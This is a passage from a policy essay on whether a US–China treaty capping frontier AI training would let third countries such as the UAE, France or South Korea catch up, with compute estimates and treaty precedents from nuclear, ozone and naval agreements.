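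In every row with a limit, the outsider gains on the leaders, but its model is weaker than it would have been without the limit because it has less to learn from. The result depends on how fast the outsider can improve alone, which nobody has measured for any third country. If it could keep improving by 2 points a month without help, it would reach 186 in every case.

The example leaves out what the leaders might lose by keeping their models private. AI companies pay for research partly with money from customers and investors, and both might lose interest in a company with nothing new to sell. The longer a limit on release lasted, the more it might also slow development. A government that wanted the private models for its armed forces or intelligence agencies could make up the lost funding.

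Even a limit on development would not completely stop the leaders' progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's warning that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Larsen and his co-authors expect that a company with those methods ready could advance very quickly once the limit ended, and perhaps return close to its old path. An outsider that had moved 6 points ahead might keep that lead for only a few months.

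A middle course would let companies develop and sell new models but make them wait before using them for their own AI research. The wait would slow the feedback by which AI helps to build better AI. Lifland and his co-authors suggest nine months. The later *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a wait that covers only use inside the company from one that also covers outside customers. A wait that covered only inside use could help third countries more than any other rule discussed here. An American company could sell its newest model to a French developer, which could immediately use it to design its own next model, while the American company's researchers had to work with one that was nine months old.

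## Which third countries could reach the frontier, and how quickly

A limit on American and Chinese developers would bring a third country to the frontier only if a developer there could train a model about as large as theirs. That takes chips, electricity, money and experienced staff. Having made competitive models before also helps, because customers and investors want evidence that a developer can do the work.

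Suppose the two leaders accepted a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the frontier threshold in the American chip rule of January 2025. A chip like Nvidia's H100, running at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run at the cap would take about 320,000 of them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the cost of a slightly smaller site in Abu Dhabi, with the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, at $7.6 billion and its power at 200 megawatts (MW). At the same cost and power per chip, the run would need about $9.6 billion of equipment and buildings and 250 MW, a quarter of the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

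A developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, so its total bill would be several times larger. A rich government could still pay this if it cared enough. Staff are harder to get. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but neither has a developer at the frontier.

A country can have chips on its soil without being able to use them. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, separate the activities of a country's own companies from the activities that take place on its territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position in the AI supply chain, but Vietnam hosts four. Neither link is enough to give a government control. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start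 of 2024. A new data centre in a third country may well hold chips owned by an American company and train an American company's models.

### Eight candidates

The build times in the table come from a Carnegie Endowment study, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). *The Compute Coalition* estimates how long a 100 MW data centre takes to go from final approval to first operation in ten countries, which do not include Saudi Arabia or Japan. A dash means a figure is missing, not that the country has no data centres.

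| Country | Months to build | Large AI projects | Who controls them | A local model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 200 MW due in December 2026, 1,000 MW in early 2028 | G42 probably owns the chips, OpenAI uses them | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Saudi Arabia | – | About 1,000 MW, planned | Terms not public | Humain |
| South Korea | 40 | No major site known to be running in June 2026 | Korean companies and government (planned chips) | LG |
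| Japan | – | – | – | Preferred Networks |
| France | 24–36 | 1,400 MW, planned | MGX (Emirati) and Mistral | Mistral |
| United Kingdom | 34 | – | – | Google DeepMind (American-owned) |
| Canada | 24–36 | – | – | Cohere |
| India | 24–36 | Google hub in Visakhapatnam, planned | Google | Sarvam AI |

Speed matters more than cheap electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated that a one-year delay costs an American site $543 million over its life, while doubling the electricity price costs $441 million. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin 2026), finds that the cost of producing AI computing differs by only 12 to 20 per cent across 85 countries, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells for much the same price everywhere. Buyers' doubts about a country's laws, finances or alliances can easily outweigh that difference.

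### The Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the largest projects of any candidate. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* summarises media reports that the Trump administration agreed in May 2025 to let the country buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. G42, an Emirati AI company, would receive a fifth of them, and American companies working on the same 5,000 MW campus in Abu Dhabi would receive the rest. An unnamed American official said the world's most powerful training site in 2029 might be in the UAE.

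The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that G42 promised 200 MW in 2026 and the full 1,000 MW within three years. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed no computing power in operation there. It expected the first 200 MW in December and the rest around January 2028. But its latest satellite image was a year old, and a similar Emirati data centre in Ajman had been delayed by more than a year.

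The first phase of the UAE data centre could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 114 days once it is running. But OpenAI would train the model, so even under a cap that applied only on American and Chinese soil, the UAE would host a frontier data centre and still lack a frontier developer of its own.

G42's own allotment gives the UAE a better chance of building capability. Its fifth of the 500,000 chips a year would be 100,000. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about that many Nvidia GB200 chips in December 2025 and drew a little over 200 MW, so G42 could fill a site as big as Stargate UAE's first phase every year. It is unclear whether Washington would let G42 pool the chips for one large Emirati model. Just Security's 2025 article noted that neither side had said how the United States would check how the chips were used.

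The war between the United States and Iran in 2026 has made the Gulf riskier. It disrupted the Emirati ports that receive building materials, and Iran's military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the UAE first among the ten countries they compare for the value of a new data centre, 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States. In their scenario of a long war, with a year's delay and more expensive insurance, the UAE falls to sixth, 7.8 per cent behind the United States.

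Saudi Arabia's deal is smaller and less advanced. The country was to get about 1,000 MW of AI computing, starting with an order of 18,000 chips. Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, then the largest AI cluster in the world, already had 200,000.

### Asia, Europe and Canada

South Korea has strong companies but almost no large AI data centres. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to companies including Samsung and Hyundai, but in June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major cluster running there. The bottleneck is electricity supply. More than half of the country's recent grid upgrades have run late, and one power line to the Seoul region is eight years behind schedule. Unlike the UAE, South Korea would probably own most of the chips it hosted.

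Japan and the UAE account for nearly two thirds of the investment in national AI programmes that governments have disclosed, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank CNAS. But some Japanese capital goes abroad, as with SoftBank's part in Stargate UAE, and no Japanese developer has yet come close to the American and Chinese leaders.

France has Mistral, probably the strongest developer on the list that is not American-owned. Mistral has released competitive open-weight models since 2023, but its planned 1,400 MW data centre depends on MGX, the Emirati technology investor. The French government has prepared sites where builders can start quickly, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's largest projects to at most match what the leaders built years earlier. They estimate that all of Europe's major AI data centres together have less computing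 power than a single site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

Britain has the best staff because Google DeepMind is in London. But Google owns DeepMind, so a limit on American companies would bind it too. Britain would benefit only if researchers left to start or join a British company, which would then have to wait for power. Connecting a site to the grid takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere, though developers who generate their own electricity can start sooner.

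Canada has cheap power and a cold climate that reduces cooling costs. If American projects took a year longer than they do now, Canada would overtake the United States in the Carnegie ranking. Canada's best-known developer, Cohere, sells models to businesses and has not tried to build the largest ones.

India ranks fifth and would rise to second if it could build a year faster, which is doubtful. The American company Colt needed six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai after buying the land. Google's planned $15 billion hub in Visakhapatnam, announced in October 2025, would add a great deal of computing capacity that Google controls.

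None of the eight countries has everything it needs to reach the frontier. The UAE has chips on order, Britain has skilled people, and France has a developer with a track record. The MGX–Mistral project already combines Emirati money with a French developer, and it may be a better guide to how a third country would reach the frontier than any single national programme.

### How long catching up takes

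Suppose a treaty caps the size of the leaders' training runs, and an outsider's largest run is one fiftieth of the cap. If the outsider's largest run grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches the cap after ln 50 ÷ ln g years. That is 2.8 years with fourfold growth and 5.6 years with doubling. The treaty, the one-fiftieth ratio and the growth rates are all assumptions chosen for illustration.

Actual growth rates suggest something in between. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, found that the computing power used to train the most notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to early 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Growth in new supply has slowed. The computing power of the chips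 sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026).

I have no comparable estimate of the gap.

Most of these countries have no good public figure for the size of their largest training run. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* calculates from Epoch AI's data that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power behind frontier models, which is consistent with a large gap but doesn't establish its size. The table therefore uses three possible gaps. A gap of 150 could arise if the outsider's runs were one fiftieth as large as the leaders' and the leaders' better methods also got three times as much out of each operation.

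| Outsider's growth each year | Gap of 10 | Gap of 50 | Gap of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 3.3 times | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 4.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 5.6 years | 7.2 years |

The row for 2.5 seems the most realistic starting point, because it describes a country that keeps the same share of new chips. To grow fourfold a year, a country would have to raise its share by 60 per cent every year. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's chip supply, as Epoch AI notes, but their revenue was rising fast and they did not need an American export licence.

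A rising cap makes catching up much slower. If the cap doubled every year, an outsider growing fourfold a year would only halve the gap each year, and would need 5.6 years to catch up instead of 2.8 under a fixed cap. One growing 2.5 times a year would need more than 17 years, and one that only doubled each year would never catch up. Most of the pacing proposals from American companies and researchers involve rising limits.

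Growth is also less smooth than the formula implies, because one large data centre can close most of the gap at once. Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP and an outsider's largest run uses one fiftieth of that, or about 6,400 H100s for 90 days. If the outsider built a copy of Stargate UAE's first phase, it could reach the cap with its next big run. Adding the 114 days of training to the build times above gives about 26 months in the UAE, 38 in Britain and 44 in South Korea. Those times exclude finding land and getting permits, and a new site can take another year to reach full capacity, so the total is again between two and five years.

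A team that went from 6,400 chips to 253,000 in one step would probably waste a lot of time and money, as Hyundai did with its first memory chips.

A one-year pause would end before any of the eight countries caught up, even on the most generous row of the table. A cap that stayed at the same level for five years would give several of them time to catch up, if they could get the chips.

### What Korea could buy in 1983

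Samsung and its Korean rivals relied on foreign designs and machines, much as an AI developer in France or India does now. But in the 1980s the suppliers wanted to sell, and neither the US nor the Japanese government tried to stop them. When Hitachi refused to share a design with Goldstar, the decision was Hitachi's own, and Goldstar could ask other companies.

An entrant today needs AI processors designed by American companies, mostly Nvidia. One foundry in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Stanford HAI. The foundry prints the chips with Dutch machines, and the processors also use Korean memory. American export rules cover most of this supply chain, so the US government can block sales to an entrant even when every supplier wants to sell.

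China cannot yet offer much of an alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's first announced deployment abroad, in Malaysia in 2025, involved only 3,000 chips. China has struggled to replace Nvidia despite a huge domestic market and years of state support, so a middle-sized country is unlikely to do it within the life of a treaty.

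Entry is easier now in one respect, because anyone can download and study a strong Chinese open-weight model for free, whereas Samsung paid heavy royalties for its technology. But these free models also make it harder to earn money while catching up. Samsung could sell a 64K chip that was a generation old because computer makers still needed it. A developer whose model is a year behind has to compete with one that is free to download. A US–China limit on open releases would remove that competitor, but also much of what the developer was learning from.

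### The countries that supply the chips

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan differ from the other countries because the two leaders need things they make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how demand from AI companies is straining the supply of advanced processors, memory and packaging (the step that joins them into one unit). Epoch AI also estimates that, without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so its decisions could greatly affect China's AI industry. They also affect Nvidia, which has few other places to buy that memory.

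Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil think holding a chokepoint like this is useful in almost any future, and most useful if AI advances fast and the best models stay far ahead of the cheap ones (*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Chatham House, the British think tank, similarly argues for specialising in one part of the supply chain.

Suppliers such as South Korea have leverage, but it is awkward to use. When Washington made TSMC and Samsung choose between Huawei and American tools in 2020, both gave up Huawei. If South Korea threatened to withhold memory chips, it would put its largest export at risk and might face the same kind of pressure in return. Suppliers seem more likely to use their position quietly to ask for a guaranteed allotment of processors, access to the best models or a say in the rules. A guaranteed allotment would not by itself produce a South Korean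 frontier model, but it could give the country the chips to try training one.

### Would a deal open a path or close it?

The best argument that a deal would help third countries is that it could give some of them time to catch up. If the US and China kept their training runs at the same size for several years and chips stayed on sale, at least the UAE and France could plausibly train models as large as theirs. Without a deal, US and Chinese runs might grow as fast as those of the UAE and France, which would probably never catch up.

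Others expect the two powers to pull further ahead. Gideon Rachman wrote after the Shenzhen summit that smaller nations were already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI would make this worse (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, The Straits Times, 2026). Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, pointed out that middle powers control neither computing power nor the best models, so their access depends on the foreign policy of the countries that do (*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

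An episode in June 2026 supports this view. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government ordered it to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Washington later lifted the order, but allies had learned how quickly it could act, even without a treaty. A treaty would give it another reason to restrict access, since a country that overtook the two signatories would undermine their agreement.

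The pessimists seem to me to be right about the present.

The skeptics have the stronger evidence, because the United States has already refused chips and models to friendly countries, while no outsider has yet caught up during a pause. The optimistic case depends on the United States continuing to sell to countries it has promised not to race.

Countries could reach the cap sooner through joint projects. If five countries, each with runs one fiftieth of the cap, put their chips and staff into a single run, the gap would fall from 50-fold to 10-fold. At 2.5-fold annual growth, they would reach the cap in 2.5 years instead of 4.3. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the leaders alone but that together they can keep a real choice. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) favours small groups whose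 members have complementary strengths over attempts at complete independence.

Leicht goes further and wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models together. In an interview that Reed introduces, he estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the roughly $670 billion that the largest American technology companies will spend on computing in 2026. If half of the money went on data centres at the price Epoch AI expects for Stargate UAE, it would buy more than 6,000 MW, more than the capacity of the whole campus planned in Abu Dhabi.

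The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* disputes that this is a good use of the money. It describes the contest to build frontier AI as one that middle powers "were never going to win" and urges them to compete on how well they use AI.

Shared projects also have a discouraging record. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large shared AI data centres, and a year later nobody had started building one. By contrast, OpenAI's site in Abilene went from its first delivery of chips to an estimated 100,000 chips in the second half of 2025. A joint AI developer would need its members to promise to buy from it, which computer makers would not do for U.S. Memories in 1990.

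Membership would also be a problem, because a club of democracies would leave out the UAE, which is one of the two biggest public investors and builds fastest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a democratic coalition that includes the United States. That would solve the chip problem, but the coalition would hardly be independent of an American treaty with China. A group that included South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have the most to bargain with, because the United States could not easily refuse processors to countries whose memory, materials and machines are used to make them.

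## Treaty rules that keep non-members from gaining

A US–China treaty limiting frontier AI would work only while no other country overtook its members. Governments have faced the same problem when limiting nuclear exports, ozone-destroying chemicals and battleships. They brought in the countries that supplied the technology, put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage, delayed the limits until enough countries had joined, or let members exceed the limits if an outsider did. An AI treaty could include all four rules, but each has known weaknesses.

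### Bringing in the suppliers

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. India had not signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, so the treaty did not forbid the test. The NPT required its members to make their nuclear exports subject to inspection, but France, a major supplier, had not signed it either. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including France, the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

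The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps lists of nuclear materials and equipment. Each member agrees to export listed items only to buyers that accept certain conditions, and enforces this through its own export law. Since 1992, a buyer without nuclear weapons has had to accept inspections of all its nuclear material, including material it made itself. A few suppliers can therefore restrict countries that have not signed any agreement.

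Pakistan got around the early rules. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took home designs for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and Pakistan bought many of the parts separately from European companies. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Members also make exceptions for countries they favor. In 2008 the group waived its inspection rule for India at the request of the United States, although India had not signed the NPT.

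For AI chips the list of essential suppliers is shorter. A group of the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would control nearly all production of advanced chips. It could sell to any country whose developers kept their training runs below the cap. But chips bought to run models can later be used to train them, so the sellers would need to know how buyers used their chips for years after the sale. The suppliers would also lose sales, and South Korea would have to give up its chance of reaching the AI frontier.

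In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang compared advanced chips to the materials for nuclear weapons and urged governments to track the chips, mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. A supplier agreement with that aim would not stop France or the UAE from training a frontier model.

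An AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could keep third countries from gaining, if they signed it. The NPT recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members agreed not to have nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. In an AI version, third countries might accept a lower limit on training than the leaders in return for chips and access to the leaders' models. A country that thought it could reach the frontier would have good reason to refuse, or to hurry to get there before the cut-off date. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons.

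### The supply-chain pact of November 2026

The closest thing to a supplier group for AI is Pax Silica, an initiative that the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. It does not include China. On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen summit, some of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

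Reports differ on how many governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the State Department's list of ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) counts nine, following the Financial Times, whose list, as repeated by the Thai news site RYT9, omits Singapore. Ten is the better figure because the State Department organised the signing.

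The Financial Times also reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign within days. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, still lists only the original ten.

The signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, know-how and manufacturing equipment that could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The governments proposed five working groups and called for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules. They did not write a common list of controlled goods or set binding joint limits on exports to China, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

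The pact is therefore very different from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members share a list of items and a rule for each. The signatories include South Korea, which makes memory chips, and Japan, which makes materials and machines, but the pact lacks the Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories that Nvidia depends on. The Netherlands and Taiwan do belong to the wider initiative, Pax Silica. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands as a member, and Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean also mentions criticism that the initiative is unfocused, centred on the United States and not binding. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that the European Commission has confirmed that the original Pax Silica declaration has no legal force (Tao (2026),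 in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*).

The November declaration does not name China, but China took it as hostile. On 16 November a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not divide the field by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain".

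This objection would matter a lot if Washington wanted to use the same partners to enforce a deal with Beijing. The Soviet Union belonged to the nuclear group from the start, which is partly why the group could work during the Cold War. China, by contrast, would have to rely on an arrangement that the United States built to guard against China. China is also a supplier, above all of rare earths, and one of the pact's purposes is to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals.

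The other signatories might object even more. South Korea, Japan, India, Britain and the UAE are among the countries most likely to gain from American and Chinese restraint. They joined a partnership that promises them access to technology, and Washington would be asking them to use that partnership to restrict themselves. France, whose developer Mistral could also gain, is already among the initiative's loudest critics in Europe, according to Tao.

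### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Its negotiators worried that CFC factories would move to countries that had not signed. Article 4 therefore required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol's start in 1989. Members later also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products that contained CFCs from those countries.

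A country outside the Montreal Protocol could still make CFCs, but it could not sell them, or refrigerators that used them, to most of the world's buyers. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in February 1992, before the ban on products took effect. Countries also had other reasons to join, notably the fund that members created in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Nearly every country eventually joined, so members rarely had to restrict trade with non-members.

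Article 4 also let members trade with a country that had not signed if that country could show it was keeping to the limits.

The same threat could cancel an outsider's gain from an AI deal if it were big enough. In the three-producer example, the leaders' agreement raises the outsider's profit from $625 to $1,111, so a trade ban would have to take away at least $486, or 44 per cent of the new profit, to cancel the gain. If the outsider's profits are spread evenly over its sales, a ban would do this when half of its customers are in member countries but not when only 30 per cent are. A developer that could support itself on sales to Europe, India and the Gulf would have little to fear from losing American and Chinese customers.

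Refusing to sell chips would hurt an outsider much more than refusing to buy its AI services. A ban on buying might also be hard to enforce, because a limit on American and Chinese models would leave American and Chinese customers looking for better ones. Illegal imports of CFCs became a serious problem in the United States in the 1990s, after the legal supply had shrunk. Customs officers could at least seize cylinders of gas, whereas anyone in California could download an open-weight model that a French company published above the limit.

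The ozone negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. They dropped the idea as impractical because inspectors could not tell from the finished product whether a factory had used CFCs. An AI treaty would face the same problem with software or drugs designed with a forbidden model.

### Waiting until enough countries have joined

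The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two thirds of the world's 1986 CFC consumption, had ratified it. This protected early members from being bound while most of their competitors were not. The threshold used consumption from 1986, the year before the signing, so no country could improve its position by using more CFCs during the negotiations. Enough countries ratified for the protocol to start in January 1989, less than 16 months after the signing.

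A two-thirds threshold would be far too low for AI, because the United States would pass it alone. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has 72 per cent of the computing capacity that companies have added since 2022, and China has 10 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent would require countries with nearly half of the other 18 per cent to join as well before the treaty bound anyone.

A treaty can also require certain countries to ratify it before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed countries, and 30 years later it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have never ratified it. Each listed country can block the treaty, so it can ask for good terms in return for ratifying. A list of chip suppliers would be shorter, but it would have to include Taiwan, which cannot join most treaties because most governments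 do not recognise it as a state.

Waiting for the threshold also worsens the outsider problem, because companies in third countries could spend the time buying chips while the leaders go on making more capable models. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had a threshold of 55 countries and 55 per cent of rich countries' emissions, took more than seven years from adoption to entry into force. Several third countries could build a frontier-scale data centre in half that time. Members could reduce the risk by tracking chips and restricting their sale from the day of signing, so that only the training cap waits for the threshold.

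### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed AI treaty text treats outsiders more harshly than any of these precedents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments stop work towards superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at every mental task, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction if companies built it with present methods. Scher and colleagues expect that a US–China agreement without worldwide enforcement would fail once the next country caught up, "likely in a couple of years", and that China would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone.

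The limits are very low by current standards.

| Training | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, obtain approval, use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the cap in the earlier examples. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that threshold. Members could keep using those models, but they would have to put any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared and monitored site. A technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

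Scher and colleagues hope that nearly every country will join, although the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council. Countries that join could use AI chips under supervision, and might receive security guarantees or access to data centres. But any training run between the two limits would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. To join, a country such as France would therefore have to let two rival powers decide which of these runs its developers could carry out.

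A country that stayed out would lose access to chips altogether. Under Article I of the draft, only members may own or run, without supervision, AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence. Members would control exports of chips and of the machines that make them, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could take stronger action to disrupt a project. Every member would have to help with reasonable measures against development in non-member countries, or at least not obstruct them. The Montreal Protocol was much milder, since it cut a non-member's trade in CFCs but did not try to close its factories.

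Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear status as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the NPT but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States. It could make a similar declaration about AI.

Refusing to export chips works only against countries that do not already have them. At the speed used in the earlier examples, 320 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 90 days, and at $25,000 each they would cost $8 million. But breaking the limit would not put an outsider ahead, because members would still have their old models. To match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the outsider would need about 32,000 chips for the same 90 days. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, once running, could train such a model in 11 days. The treaty would therefore need the UAE as a member from the start, or the American companies involved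 would have to stop supplying and using the site.

Better methods would also weaken the export controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, the outsider would need about 130 chips instead of 32,000, which inspectors could easily miss. The draft therefore bans research that would make frontier AI more efficient. The ban would bind only members, but an outsider with few chips could not test many new ideas, and without the leaders' published work its methods would probably improve much more slowly than the estimate implies.

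Scher and colleagues believe that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress every other developer. This claim is plausible for small states that import everything, but less so for Britain, France or India, which have nuclear weapons and could take great offence at foreign attempts to disrupt their data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the will for such a treaty, and propose to reach it in stages, beginning with transparency and trust-building.

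### Letting members respond to an outsider

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s were less aggressive and let members build more if an outsider did. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. In London in 1930, France and Italy would not accept the main limits on smaller warships, so the other three added what became known as the escalator clause. If a country outside those limits built ships that threatened a member's security, that member could announce that it would build more, and the other two could increase their fleets in proportion.

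Japan left the naval treaty system at the end of 1936. That year the United States, Britain and France had signed a new treaty that limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and in 1938, when it would not say what it was building, the three members raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. Japan had already begun the *Yamato*, a ship of about 64,000 tons.

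The clause preserved the treaty for a while, but it depended on information that Japan did not give. It also put the most cautious member at a disadvantage. Britain had to order guns before Japan answered to finish its next battleships on time, so it ordered 14-inch guns and kept them. The United States, whose new ships were less far along, switched to 16-inch guns. Similarly, an AI company that had broken up its largest cluster to comply with a cap would take longer to respond than one that had kept its cluster in use for other work.

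Countries have also left two-power treaties because of outsiders. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. When President George W. Bush announced in 2001 that the United States would leave, he said the treaty stood in the way of protecting Americans from terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews the exit terms of this treaty and several others and suggests terms for AI.

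Finke imagines an agreement to cap training that China and the members of NATO have signed but a few less advanced countries have not. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, if "extraordinary events" justified it.

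Finke's withdrawal clause is meant for a case where a non-member that has fallen well behind gets enough chips to train at the cap. Members should have time to respond before it finishes its data centre. The fastest planned site of a gigawatt or more will take about 12 months to build, and the fastest any company has completed a frontier data centre is about four months. Finke therefore chose a notice period of four months, which is shorter than in almost three quarters of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the clause.

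Four months looks short compared with the Carnegie Endowment's estimates, which run from 22 months for a 100 MW site in the UAE to 40 in South Korea. A treaty that is easy to leave is also less reassuring, because each member has to allow for the chance that the other may be preparing to leave. Finke likewise rates a clause based on extraordinary events high for preserving sovereignty but low for showing whether the danger has really passed and for being easy to verify. Members have also disagreed over whether an exit was lawful, as they did when North Korea left the NPT in 2003.

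Members might still be able to withdraw even if the treaty leaves out the withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a country to withdraw, under strict conditions, after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a non-member having a realistic chance of overtaking the members is one of the likelier situations to meet those conditions.

An escalator clause, which raises the cap as outsiders approach it, might be safer than an exit clause because members would stay bound to each other. Suppose the cap rose whenever an outsider's largest training run reached half of it. If the outsider's runs grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need about nine more months to reach the old cap, so members would have some warning. But one large data centre can close most of the gap at once, as the Abu Dhabi site shows. The trigger should therefore depend on the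 chips an outsider has installed or ordered, which would give members more warning than waiting for its finished models.

Either kind of clause also makes it less attractive to overtake the leaders. If an outsider passed the cap, American and Chinese companies would still have their chips and could have larger models within about seven months, after four months' notice and a 90-day training run. Few investors would pay nearly $10 billion for a lead that short. An outsider could still do well by stopping just below the trigger, much as Korean companies did well for years before anyone took action against them.

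### What trade law allows

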